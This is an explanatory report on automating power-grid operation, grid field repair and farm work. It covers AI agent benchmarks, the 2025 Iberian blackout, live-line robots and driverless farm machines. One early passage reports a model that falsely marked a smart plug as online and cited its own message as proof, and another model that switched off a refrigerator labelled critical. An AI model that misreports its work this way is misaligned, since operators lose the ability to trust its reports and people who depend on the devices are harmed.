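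Running the grid also requires finding and combining records. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about 761 invented devices, backed by two years of hourly readings and almost 25,000 documents. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74.2 percent overall. It answered 85 and 89 percent of questions correctly in the two groups about single devices, but only 48.7 percent when it had to compare several. The next-best model on comparisons scored 13.3 percent. Missing evidence doesn't fully explain these failures, since Kimi K3 gathered about two-thirds of the evidence it needed and still got fewer than 3 percent of the comparisons right. A planner deciding which of five ageing transformers to take out of service first would have to make this kind of comparison.

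The closest thing to an emergency test used a simulated house. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine medium-sized and large language models on preparing a home for a power cut, rationing its battery during the cut and restoring its devices afterwards. Across 810 trials, the models had four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B repaired 96 and 94 percent of the faults, while GPT-5 nano repaired 20 percent.

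Some of the failures would be dangerous in a control room. GPT-5 mini couldn't reconnect a television's smart plug, so it sent a message that marked the plug as online, then treated that message as evidence that the plug was working. A grid agent that did the same could convince a dispatcher that a breaker had opened when it had not. Another model switched off a refrigerator that the researchers had labelled critical. Several models saved more of the battery when software was used to improve their instructions, but partly by supplying less power to critical devices. The share of critical demand that Qwen 3.8 27B met fell from 84 to 62 percent.

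### What control rooms are trying

Grid companies have begun by using AI for paperwork and advice. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, announced a pilot of Genie, a program from the software company OATI that uses generative AI to help process requests to take equipment out of service. Engineers had been reading these requests and the related reports themselves. A misread date might put two lines out of service at once, but a planner has time to catch the mistake.

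Other systems are still research projects. GridMind uses language models to run power-system studies, and Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of agents for industrial analysis. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory designed eGridGPT to suggest actions to control-room operators and test them first on a simulated copy of the grid. The operator then decides whether to carry them out.

North American rules are also written on the assumption that a person gives the orders. NERC, the body that sets the continent's mandatory reliability standards, defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. Relays and frequency controls act without such a command, but they follow settings that engineers fixed in advance. An AI dispatcher that devised and carried out its own switching plans would not fit easily into either category.

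### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years and the first due to excessive voltage.

Operators control voltage through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while producing it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines can produce it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less. Operators can lower it with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so this equipment has to be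 close to where the voltage needs correcting.

Spain was short of voltage control that day. Only ten conventional power stations were providing it, according to Bialek, and few were in the south-west, where most of the solar farms are. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that a generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

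The daily plan assumed that every plant would meet its legal obligations, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). Several large plants absorbed less reactive power than the plan required. Wind and solar farms couldn't make up the difference, because Spanish rules tied their reactive power to their output, regardless of the voltage.

Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid for about five minutes from 12:03 and again for about three minutes from 12:19. Operators in Spain and France followed their agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and cutting exports from Spain to France, and the swings died down. But the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the voltage was still within its limits.

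Red Eléctrica was already asking Portugal to take less power and calling on more gas or other thermal plants, as Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) recounts. Neither could help in time, because Portugal's operator could make the change at 12:45 at the earliest and the fastest plant needed about 90 minutes to warm up. The sequence in this table follows ENTSO-E's findings and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

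| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points. Over the next minute, large wind and solar farms cut their output by about 500 MW and smaller ones by 208 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, which removes 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, which removes 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar farms in several regions start to disconnect, which removes 928 MW within about a second. |
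| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | Relays cut the ordinary lines to France. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops, and the blackout is complete. |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage further, which made other plants disconnect.

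### Were people too slow?

Many people have concluded from the blackout that human operators are too slow to stop a cascade, and the timings support this. Operators had 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise to the loss of the Granada transformer, and another 27 seconds until the blackout was complete. Unused shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators in Spain had to connect them by hand. According to Gouverneur's list of voltage controls, they also had to switch lines and adjust transformers by hand. Bialek notes that about half of the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. ENTSO-E's experts recommend that grid operators automate their shunt reactors too, and the experts' simulations suggest that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

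Automatic equipment also caused much of the damage. Power Magazine reports that some generators were set to disconnect before the voltage reached the legal limit, and that some disconnected at once when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of power. It cut off customers who were absorbing reactive power, which pushed the excessive voltage even higher. Bialek adds that blocking load shedding would not have saved the grid.

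Portugal shows what well-chosen automatic controls can do. Its larger wind and solar farms help control voltage, and none of its plants disconnected until 12:33:18, when the collapse in Spain was already bringing down the Portuguese grid. Neither this kind of control nor a switch that connects a reactor at a set voltage needs AI.

AI might have been more useful earlier in the day. Voltages had been unusually variable since about 10:30, and the operators had minutes or hours to make their most important decisions. A program that simulated each step of the procedure to counter the swings could have warned that the voltage would rise and proposed which reactors to reconnect first. But it would have needed accurate data. If its forecast had relied on the daily plan's assumption that every power station would do what the rules required, it would also have been too optimistic.

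### Rebuilding the grid

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A black start therefore begins with stations that need no outside supply, often hydroelectric ones that can open their water gates using a battery or a small diesel generator. Operators use the first station to energise a line, connect some customers and start a second station. This creates a small working grid, called an island. They must add customers in small blocks, because a large block would drag the frequency down, and watch the voltage, which rises on long lines that carry little power. Before joining two islands, they must match their frequencies and voltages.

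Spain could also draw power from its neighbours. According to the timeline that ENTSO-E (2025) published soon after the blackout, operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04. By about 13:30, several Spanish hydroelectric stations had begun black starts. Attempts to build islands failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones.

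Portugal depended on two black-start stations because Spain, its only land neighbour, was dark too. Both stations failed at first, but one succeeded at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and the other at 17:26. A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the restoration. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at about 04:00, after nearly 16 hours. Some Spanish customers waited longer, but 99.95 percent of Spain's demand was back by 07:00, according to Red Eléctrica (2025).

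The blackout didn't test another common conclusion, that only people can rebuild a grid, because nobody tried to do it with software. People rebuilt this one, and they had to change their plans when black starts failed. Programs could plausibly help to plan the order of switching, calculate how many customers an island can take and synchronise islands.

The problems that slowed people down would also have slowed software. Voice communications failed at local network companies and power stations, though the transmission operators' systems kept working. Solar panels that operators could neither monitor nor control made the islands unstable. If a substation loses communications, an AI dispatcher can't read its instruments or work its switches, but a company with field crews can send someone to do both.

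ENTSO-E's experts want realistic black-start tests and joint training exercises at least every three years. They also want at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on public networks. Practice matters because blackouts on this scale are so rare that an operator may never face one in their career, and de-skilling could make the first attempt even harder. An AI system would also lack this experience and would have to learn almost entirely from simulations.

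The need to restore power after a blackout also limits how far a company can cut its control-room staff. Spanish operators worked in three main restoration areas at once while dealing with neighbouring countries, power stations and local networks. Even if software handled ordinary dispatch well enough for two people to cover the night shift, the company would still need a way to bring in many more within the first hour of a blackout, when phones, trains and traffic lights might not be working.

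## Inspecting and repairing the grid in the field

Control-room software can open a switch a hundred kilometres away, but a person or a robot has to go to the site to mend a broken wire. Field work includes three increasingly difficult jobs. Inspection needs a good view of the equipment but no contact with it. A standard repair, such as replacing a cracked insulator, follows a known procedure on equipment that is still in place. Storm repair is harder because poles and wires may be lying across a road, far from where the drawings show them.

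| | Inspection | Standard repair on a live line | Storm repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Read a gauge or spot a hot joint | Locate a thin, swaying wire to within about a centimetre | Work out what has broken and which fallen wires are live |
| Reach | A clear view | Two arms at the top of a pole | Anywhere from a ditch to a treetop |
| Force control | None | Grip and strip a wire without damaging it | Cut and lift heavy wood and wire under tension |
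| Insulation | Distance from live parts | Arms, tools and vehicle that withstand the line's voltage | The same, in rain and mud |
| Travel | A fixed route | A vehicle parked close to the pole | Blocked roads, floods and soft ground |

### Inspection

Robots already do a good deal of inspection. According to a 2020 count cited in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 patrol robots were in full operation at outdoor substations worldwide. In China's Hunan province, drones follow preset routes along every line of 35 kilovolts (kV) or more, according to the provincial newspaper 湖南日报 (2026). *Guangdong power company trains robots for key tasks* (Li, 2026) reports that Guangdong's grid company has more than 10,000 drones, which make about 500,000 flights a year. That is about one flight a week per drone.

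The Hunan company says its drones are more than five times as efficient as people on foot, and the Guangdong company says 2.5 times. The companies probably measure efficiency differently, so neither figure shows how many inspectors a drone replaces.

Elsewhere, drones may still need a person at each site. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), citing a 2020 source, describes pilots who drive to each site to fly the drone. It also reports that the US has 6.3 million miles of distribution lines and that utilities typically check each line for overgrown trees only once every few years.

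A transmission company in Thailand tried inspection robots at two high-voltage substations, one outdoors and one indoors. The robots completed more than 150 rounds and covered more than 600 inspection points. They read gauges, checked whether circuit breakers were open or closed, and took thermal images. Staff normally take thermal images every six months, but the robots made their rounds more often. On one round, a robot found uneven temperatures in a 22 kV switch, and the company later did maintenance on that circuit.

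The robots also spotted a fake bird's nest on a transformer and a low reading on a test gauge. But fences hid some real gauges, and the robots misread or could not read types of equipment missing from their training. The company had to improve some paths for the robots' wheels. Trained staff still checked every suspicious thermal image and decided how to respond.

More frequent rounds can make up for a robot that misses faults at random, but not for one that misses the same gauge every time because it is behind a fence. Before a company stops sending inspectors, it needs to know which faults its robots miss repeatedly, as well as the average share they find.

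### Working switches

Operating a manual switch is harder for a robot than inspection because the robot must touch equipment that may be live. It also has to check the switch's nameplate and its place in the switching sequence, then confirm that the switch has moved. Operating the wrong switch could cut off customers or energise a line that someone is repairing.

Liu and colleagues tested the physical step in a laboratory. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the arms of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, towards one of two neighbouring safety switches. A runtime monitor adjusted any command that would have brought the tool within 5 centimetres of the wrong switch. The robot operated the right switch in all ten rounds in which the target stayed the same, and it never operated the wrong one in twelve rounds. In a separate simulation, the monitor raised safe completions from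 five out of nine to all nine. People still chose the target and marked the cabinets and handles in the camera image before each session.

Liu and colleagues also mention a robot that attaches and removes grounding rods, which connect a dead line to earth so that people can work on it safely. The robot worked without an operator and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. With so few trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in five.

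### Repairing live lines

Live-line work lets a company repair or extend a line without cutting off its customers. Hunan's grid company does about 90,000 such jobs a year. A common one is tapping, in which workers connect a branch wire to a main line. A robot would do it roughly like this:

1. An insulated vehicle parks near the pole and lifts the robot to the line.
2. Cameras and a laser scanner locate the wires.
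3. One arm holds the wire while the other strips off its insulation and cleans the metal.
4. The arms clamp the branch wire to the main line.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Live Working Robots for 10 KV Distribution Networks*, tested a remote-controlled robot for work on live distribution networks. Its insulation withstood 45 kV for one minute, and its largest positioning error was 4.4 millimetres, within the usual limit of 10 millimetres. The robot stops moving if it receives no signal from the operator's station for 2.8 seconds.

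Beginners had difficulty judging force. Two trainees failed in 50 to 60 percent of trials when they could only feel the force through the controls. When coloured bars in their headsets also showed the force, they failed in 2 of 20 trials.

At a training ground, the robot took 1.74 hours on average to connect three wires. Industry records give a median of about 2.25 hours for people, but those jobs were done under varied conditions, and Xie and colleagues consider the comparison only a rough guide. When they switched off the software that works out where to park, the robot's average rose to 2.67 hours.

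The robot still needed two certified operators in these tests. Its wireless link has a specified range of just over 50 metres, so the operator has to be near the pole. The main benefit is that nobody has to work beside a live wire. The tests took place in mild weather and did not cover other common jobs, such as replacing insulators. Xie and colleagues also describe two jobs on real lines, in 2023 and 2025.

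Another approach is for the person and the computer to steer together. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) sets the arm's position with a weighted average:

arm position = (1 − α) × computer's position + α × operator's position

If α is 1, the operator has full control. On a live 10 kV line, the researchers set α to 0.3, so if the operator's hand slips 10 centimetres off the planned path, the arm moves only 3 centimetres off it. The arm freezes if the operator's hand moves faster than 30 centimetres a second. Three operators tried three values of α in 45 laboratory trials, and sharing control shortened the path and the time taken.

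The operator has to correct the computer's aim because glare and shiny wires cause sensor errors, and wind can move a wire by several centimetres after the computer has located it. But a fixed weight α weakens the operator's corrections. If the computer aims 3 centimetres to the right of the wire, the operator must aim 7 centimetres to the left of it to bring the arm back to the wire. A weight chosen for a calm day may therefore be wrong when it is windy.

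Chinese grid companies have used robots for many jobs on live power lines. Yijiahe, which makes such robots, claims in its *Product Introduction* that its machines have worked in more than 20 provinces and cities. In Zhenjiang, a robot replaced a damaged insulator in 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). In Tianshui, an operator remotely controlled a robot as it stripped insulation and fitted grounding rings, according to China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026). CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) reports that a robot worked in the cold at about 3,000 metres above sea level. These are mostly companies' accounts of their first successes. They show that robots can do the work, but not how often a crew has to step in.

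### State Grid's plan for 8,500 robots

State Grid, which runs the network in most of China, reportedly planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, attributes the plan to people familiar with it. Yang, in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run*, refers to an internal company document and puts the cost at 6.8 billion yuan (about US$1 billion).

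| Type of robot | Number | Budget (yuan) | Budget per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged inspectors | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 |
| Two-armed machines | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 |
| Humanoids for live-line work | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million |

The other 1 billion yuan would pay for research and training. State Grid intended to place trial orders in the first quarter and most of the rest from July.

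There is much less public evidence of purchases. As of June, the largest robot purchase disclosed in China that year was worth 236 million yuan, and the buyer was an energy services company in Yibin (许, 2026, *超2亿机器人大单，银河通用拿下*). *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (林, 2026) reports that by late September, buyers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou were regularly ordering inspection robots, and humanoids for substations had reached the tender stage. Both cities are served by China Southern Power Grid, a different company from State Grid. In November, *机器人投入电力现场* (林, 2026) still described State Grid's 8,500 robots as a plan. People in the industry said that State Grid was still running small trials and that large-scale use was several years away.

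State Grid has bought inspection robots before. Li reports that a 2023 agreement with the manufacturer Deep Robotics covered more than 1,000 substations and had led to more than 600 projects by 2025. China has roughly 100,000 substations, yet State Grid plans for robots to reach 30 percent "penetration" in key regions in 2026 and more than 80 percent in 2027.

The expected savings also depend on how many people each robot replaces. Li cites official estimates that one robot would save 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year, while a human inspector costs about 300,000. To save that much, a robot would have to replace about two or three inspectors or prevent expensive faults.

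Live-line humanoids are the least proven part of the plan, since MERICS's *Embodied AI* finds that Chinese humanoids still lack precision and mostly work in small trials. *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操* (林, 2026) reports that 93 teams entered a contest Southern Grid held in November. Fifteen reached the practical round, where their robots had to inspect a substation, switch off equipment in an emergency and check for voltage before a meter replacement. Many teams could not get their robots to open cabinet doors. Liang Shouyu, who leads AI research at a Southern Grid subsidiary, said that once thousands of robots are at work, the company can't rely on people to rescue them remotely.

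### Restoring power before a crew arrives

A self-healing network uses sensors and remote-controlled switches to isolate a fault and send power around it. It needs no robots, and fixed rules are often enough to control it.

Suppose a line supplies 2,000 customers in four sections of 500, with a remote switch between neighbouring sections. A normally open switch at the far end can connect section 4 to a second line. A tree breaks the wires in section 2.

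1. The circuit breaker at the substation opens, and all 2,000 customers lose power. The breaker closes again briefly in case the fault has cleared, then opens and stays open.
2. Sensors detected a surge of current at the start of section 2 but not at the start of section 3, so the fault must be in section 2.
3. The controller opens the switches at both ends of section 2.
4. It closes the substation breaker, which restores power to section 1.
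5. Sections 3 and 4 need 2 megawatts (MW), and the second line has 2.5 MW to spare. The controller closes the switch at the far end, which restores both sections.

After about a minute, 1,500 customers have power again. The other 500 must wait for someone to remove the tree and mend the wires. If the second line had only 1.2 MW to spare, the controller could restore section 4 but not section 3, and 1,000 customers would have to wait.

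If the repair takes three hours, customers lose about 1,525 customer-hours of power, compared with 6,000 if everyone had to wait. But if the company uses this improvement as a reason to cut its crews, and the repair then takes 12 hours, the 500 customers in section 2 alone lose 6,000 customer-hours, which cancels the benefit.

### After a storm

A storm can break both lines in this example at once, leaving the controller no route for the power. It can also damage the radio masts that carry commands to the switches. The company then needs many people in the field. In July 2026, the grid company for eastern Inner Mongolia stationed repair crews and supplies ahead of extreme weather and revised its plans for the collapse of many poles at once (人民网, 2026).

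Crews have to find the damage before they can plan the work. Once the wind drops, drones can fly over blocked roads and photograph long stretches of line. Workers must then make the site safe. A fallen wire may be live even after the substation has disconnected it, because a customer's generator can feed power back into the line. They test the wire and connect it to earth before they touch it.

The physical work of storm repair differs from site to site. A trunk resting on a wire can spring upwards when someone cuts it. A new pole may need a hole in waterlogged ground that a truck may not be able to reach. The live-line robots described above work on standing poles with intact wires, and Xie and colleagues have yet to test theirs in heavy rain or strong wind. Machines under close human control could plausibly lift poles and cut trees before robots can handle a whole repair.

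### Deciding when to withdraw a crew

A company can test a proposed staff cut against its own fault records. For each past fault, it should check whether its robots could have finished the repair with nobody at the site, whether they could have worked in that day's weather, and how long they would have taken, including travel. A repair fails the first check if a person would have had to drive the vehicle, attach markers to the wire or free a stuck arm.

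A robot's failed repair attempt delays the crew. Suppose a local crew normally restores power in three hours. A robot also takes three hours, but when it fails, a crew from farther away needs another five. If the robot fails once in ten jobs, the average restoration time rises to 3.5 hours, and customers affected by a failure wait eight hours.

The number of repair crews a company needs also depends on its worst days. Suppose a district has 300 faults a year, 180 of them standard faults in fair weather and 120 caused by storms. If robots finish 90 percent of the standard repairs, people have 138 faults left to fix, less than half as many as before. But if 80 of the storm faults fall on four days, at 20 a day, and each crew can repair four a day, the district still needs five crews on each of those days. It could borrow some from its neighbours, unless the storm has hit them too.

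## Running a farm with few workers

Tractors and combine harvesters replaced most of the workers in grain fields long ago, so automating the remaining work mainly means replacing the drivers. Many dairy farms have automated milking, their biggest daily job, but still need people to look after the animals. Growers of soft fruit and many vegetables depend on crews of pickers, whose work is much harder to automate.

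### A season on a grain farm

| Job | Machines can do alone | Machines do under watch | People still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil work | Follow a planned route in a mapped field | Work on very wet or unfamiliar ground | Attach and adjust implements, clear blockages |
| Sowing | Steer, and switch the seeder on and off | Sow where seed tubes often block | Load seed, check its depth |
| Weeding | Hoe between rows, spray weeds that a camera detects | Hoe close to young plants | Replace worn blades, deal with missed weeds |
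| Spraying | Start and stop according to the weather | Spray near houses or streams | Choose and mix chemicals, clean the tank |
| Harvest | Little outside trials | Drive a grain cart beside a combine | Drive most combines, haul grain by road |
| Storage | Dry grain and send an alert if something fails | Fill and empty bins | Test the grain, repair equipment |

Satellite navigation can keep a tractor within a few centimetres of its course, so people rarely need to be in the field to steer, but they often need to be there to refill supplies. A robot that sprays 10 hectares an hour at 100 litres per hectare would empty a 3,000-litre tank in three hours, so somebody would have to come back several times a day. Cameras can cut these visits by letting the robot spray only the weeds. The trade magazine Future Farming describes a farmer whose robot sprays 10 percent of the surface on average. At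 that rate, the same tank would last 30 hours.

### The Hands Free Hectare

In 2017, Harper Adams University in England and the company Precision Decisions grew a hectare of spring barley with nobody working in the field. A small tractor sowed, rolled and sprayed. A combine then harvested 4.5 tonnes, against a predicted 5, according to UKRI's *‘Hands-free’ crop harvested by robots in world-first trial*. The machines were common models, and their navigation system came from a drone.

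People still made the farming decisions. Drones photographed the crop, and a small ground vehicle filmed it and collected samples. An agronomist used the results to decide what to spray, where and when, and when to harvest. The project cost less than £200,000. This was far more than a hectare of barley could earn, but the aim was to test whether the idea worked. The team believed it was the first in the world to farm a crop this way, according to the British government's announcement, *Autonomous vehicles for farming* (2017).

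The university then expanded the work to a 35-hectare Hands Free Farm, according to Farmers Guardian's *Fields of the future*. Its aims included getting several machines to work together and collecting evidence on costs.

### What driverless machines would save

*Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) used experience from these projects in a computer model of an English grain farm. The model used linear programming to find the most profitable plan within fixed limits on land, labour, machine time, cash and the number of days each month dry enough for field work.

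The study compared a small driverless tractor and combine with the same machines driven by people, and with medium and large sets that also had drivers. Driverless tractors could work 22 hours a day, but dew limited every combine to 10 hours. Each driverless machine needed a person's attention for 10 percent of its time in the field. Yields were the same with or without drivers. Hired workers earned £9.75 an hour.

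The table compares the driverless machines with whichever set of machines with drivers produced the cheapest wheat. Labour includes the farmer's days on field operations and hired workers' days.

| Farm size (hectares) | Wheat cost per tonne, driverless | Wheat cost per tonne, driven | Labour days a year, driverless | Labour days a year, driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | £140 | £168 | 26 | 79 |
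| 159 | £125 | £150 | 62 | 190 |
| 284 | £122 | £136 | 112 | 120 |
| 500 | £118 | £131 | 197 | 122 |

Driverless machines cut labour by two-thirds on the two smaller farms but increased it by about 60 percent on the largest. Small machines take up to five times as long as large ones to cover the same ground, and each needs some supervision. The largest farm still saved money, mainly because its three small driverless sets cost about £273,000, compared with £723,500 for the large set with drivers.

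Much of the remaining work was hauling grain from the field. On the 284-hectare farm, hauling took 45 percent of the farmer's time on field operations and all the hired labour. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues therefore suggest prioritising the development of self-driving lorries or ways to store grain in the field.

For the smallest farm, the result also depends on what the farmer's time is worth. Driverless machines saved the farmer 53 days a year but left about £3,500 less income than the same machines with a driver. They would be worthwhile financially only if the farmer could earn more than about £67 a day doing something else.

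The assumption of equal yields matters too. The barley trial yielded 10 percent less than predicted, though it covered only one hectare in one season and the prediction may have been wrong. If driverless fields yielded 10 percent less wheat, the cost per tonne would rise by about 11 percent, which would remove nearly all the cost advantage on the two larger farms.

### What supervision costs

The cost of supervision depends on how many machines each person watches and how often the machines stop. Suppose a machine covers 2 hectares an hour and a worker costs £20 an hour. Supervision costs £10 per hectare if the worker watches one machine throughout, and £2 if the worker watches five.

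A machine that works alone and calls for help only after it stops can be cheaper still. Suppose each call takes 15 minutes of someone's time, which costs £5. The machine stands idle for half an hour, which costs another £6 if its time is worth £12 an hour. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a worker already in the field can restart a machine almost at once.

| Arrangement | Cost per hectare, one stop every 4 hours | Cost per hectare, one stop every hour |
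|---|---|---|
| One person watches one machine | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| One person watches five machines | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| Machine calls for help after it stops | £1.38 | £5.50 |

An idle machine costs much more at harvest. On the 284-hectare farm in the model, an extra eight hours of combine time in July would be worth £1,487, or £186 an hour. A half-hour stop would cost about £98, including the worker's time. If the combine stopped more than once every five hours, it would be cheaper to pay someone to watch it all day. A farmer might therefore sensibly leave a tractor unattended in spring but watch the combine in July.

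Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, used the Harper Adams model to find the most profitable amount of supervision. It ranged from 13 to 85 percent of a robot's time in the field, depending on how often the robots needed help, where the supervisor was and how many robots were working.

Some laws require farmers to have someone supervise driverless machines. Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, modelled a rule that someone must watch the machines from the field the whole time. Under this rule, growing wheat on a 66-hectare farm cost more with driverless machines than with driven ones. On a 500-hectare farm, driverless machines were still about £11 a tonne cheaper, because one person could watch them all at once. Such a rule would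 therefore favour large farms.

### Driverless machines on working farms

Beefwood Farms, a grain farm in New South Wales, has used driverless tractors for almost ten years. According to Future Farming's *One year’s experience with Agbot, what’s it been like?* (2024), it first converted a Fendt and a John Deere, then added an AgBot, a purpose-built driverless tractor from the Dutch company AgXeed. A photograph shows the AgBot starting on a 500-hectare field on a Friday evening.

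In *The Autonomous Wizard of Oz blog Part 1*, the farm's owner, Kurstjens, describes the difficulty of cropping 13,000 hectares with five permanent staff, or 2,600 hectares each. Growing Country's profile of the farm also lists up to 30 seasonal and casual workers. With all of them at work, there would be one person for about every 370 hectares. Kurstjens counts 40,000 hectares of autonomous work, equal to about three passes over the whole farm. A single crop can need more passes than that in a year, so people must have driven many of the other passes.

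SwarmFarm, an Australian company, has more than 135 robots in the field. The Queensland Department of Primary Industries reports that they have worked over 240,000 hours and covered 2.4 million hectares, which is about 10 hectares an hour. The department also says they have saved 6 million tonnes of chemicals, but that would be 2.5 tonnes per hectare, which is implausibly high.

The Australian farming magazine GroundCover reports that some of these robots carry weather stations that can start and stop the spraying. In another article, it describes a family in Western Australia that would rather have two 18-metre sprayers than one 36-metre machine, partly to fit through the gaps between obstacles. With two machines, one can also keep working while the other waits for repair.

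Poor mobile coverage can prevent a farm from using autonomous machinery. One 2,000-hectare farm in Western Australia could make only limited use of it because about 95 percent of the farm had no consistent mobile signal, according to GRDC's *Grain Automate project* (2025). A robot that stops where there is no signal can't send an alert, so the farm would need its own radio network or a satellite link.

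Manufacturers are also building driverless machines for vineyards and orchards. *Autonomous Machinery Boosts Agriculture at Agritechnica 2025* (Leonida, 2025) reports that New Holland showed two without cabs in November 2025, one battery-powered and one hybrid. Near Hopland in California, six electric robots use ultraviolet light at night to control mildew on 200 acres (81 hectares) of vines. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that a person in the field still controls them.

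How often these machines stop largely determines how many people they need, but their stoppage rates are difficult to compare. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues noted in 2021 that companies were testing many of them under non-disclosure agreements.

### Milking cows

A milking robot has a much easier job than a field robot in one respect, because it stays in one place and the cow comes to it. The process works roughly like this:

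1. A cow walks into a stall, usually attracted by feed, and the machine reads her electronic tag.
2. If she is due for milking, an arm cleans her teats and uses a camera or laser to find them.
3. The arm attaches the cups, and each cup comes off when the milk stops flowing.
4. Sensors check the milk for signs of infection. The gate opens, and the system alerts the farmer if something looks wrong.

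Around 30 percent of dairy farms in Iceland and Sweden used milking robots, according to figures from 2020 that Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues cite. The share was 7 percent in Britain and Canada, 3 percent in the United States, and below 1 percent in Australia and New Zealand. Milking robots spread partly because regulators could largely treat them as stationary industrial robots and apply existing safety rules.

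People still fetch cows that don't come to the milking robot by themselves, treat sick animals and help with difficult births. They also have to fix the robot quickly when it breaks down, so a dairy farm needs someone on call at night, whereas a driverless tractor can wait until morning for a mechanic. Suppose a robot serves 60 cows and milks each one two and a half times a day, taking 8 minutes each time. It is busy for 20 hours a day, which leaves only 4 hours spare. After a six-hour breakdown, it would need more than a day to catch up, and some cows would be in discomfort.

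### Why delicate picking lags

Wheat ripens all at once and its grain is hard, so a combine can cut every plant, beat the grain loose and sieve it without inspecting individual ears. Engineers automating a grain harvest therefore start with a machine that already does everything except drive itself. Machines can also dig up potatoes and carrots in bulk.

A strawberry plant carries ripe and unripe fruit at the same time, often behind leaves. A robot has to find each ripe berry, reach it without knocking off the fruit around it, detach it without bruising it and lay it in a punnet. It must come back every few days as more fruit ripens. Wind, shade and wet leaves change its camera images.

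A slow robot can make up for much of its lack of speed by working longer hours. A person who picks a berry every 2 seconds for 8 hours picks 14,400 berries a day. A robot that takes 6 seconds per berry but works for 20 hours picks 12,000.

Missed and damaged fruit is a bigger problem. If a robot detects 90 percent of the ripe berries, reaches 90 percent of those and picks 95 percent of those undamaged, it brings in 77 percent of the crop, and a person still has to walk every row for the rest. Growers can raise these rates by growing plants on tables and choosing varieties whose fruit hangs clear of the leaves. A farm that does this could start with robots that carry trays for human pickers and later have robots pick the easiest fruit.

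Weeding is easier to automate because the robot doesn't have to keep the weed intact. About 150 mechanical weeding robots were working on French sugar beet and vegetable farms by 2019, according to a survey that Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues cite.

### People, animals, chemicals and runaway machines

Ordinary tractors are dangerous. A safety engineer in California counted 14 tractor deaths there between 2017 and 2022, nine of them from crushing, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse. A rollover is much less likely to kill anyone if the tractor has no driver on board. But a driverless tractor can still hit a worker, a walker or a fawn, especially if a tall crop hides them from its sensors.

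Fencing would keep many people out, but Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimate that deer fencing around every 4-hectare field on the 66-hectare farm would cost about £136,000, one and a half times as much as the driverless machines.

Driverless sprayers keep people away from the spray, though somebody usually still mixes and loads the concentrated chemicals. A sprayer for plant nurseries could save up to eight weeks of full-time labour a season, according to agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries*. If a hose bursts with nobody nearby, the tank could empty into a ditch, so the sprayer needs sensors that shut off the pump when pressure drops.

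A tractor moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in 10 seconds, so a farm can't rely on someone noticing that it has left its route. Many machines therefore have a geofence, a digital boundary that should stop them if they cross it. They still need a separate emergency stop in case the navigation system is wrong about where the machine is. A German standard also requires a machine to shut down if it loses contact with its operator, which could mean frequent stops on a farm with patchy coverage.

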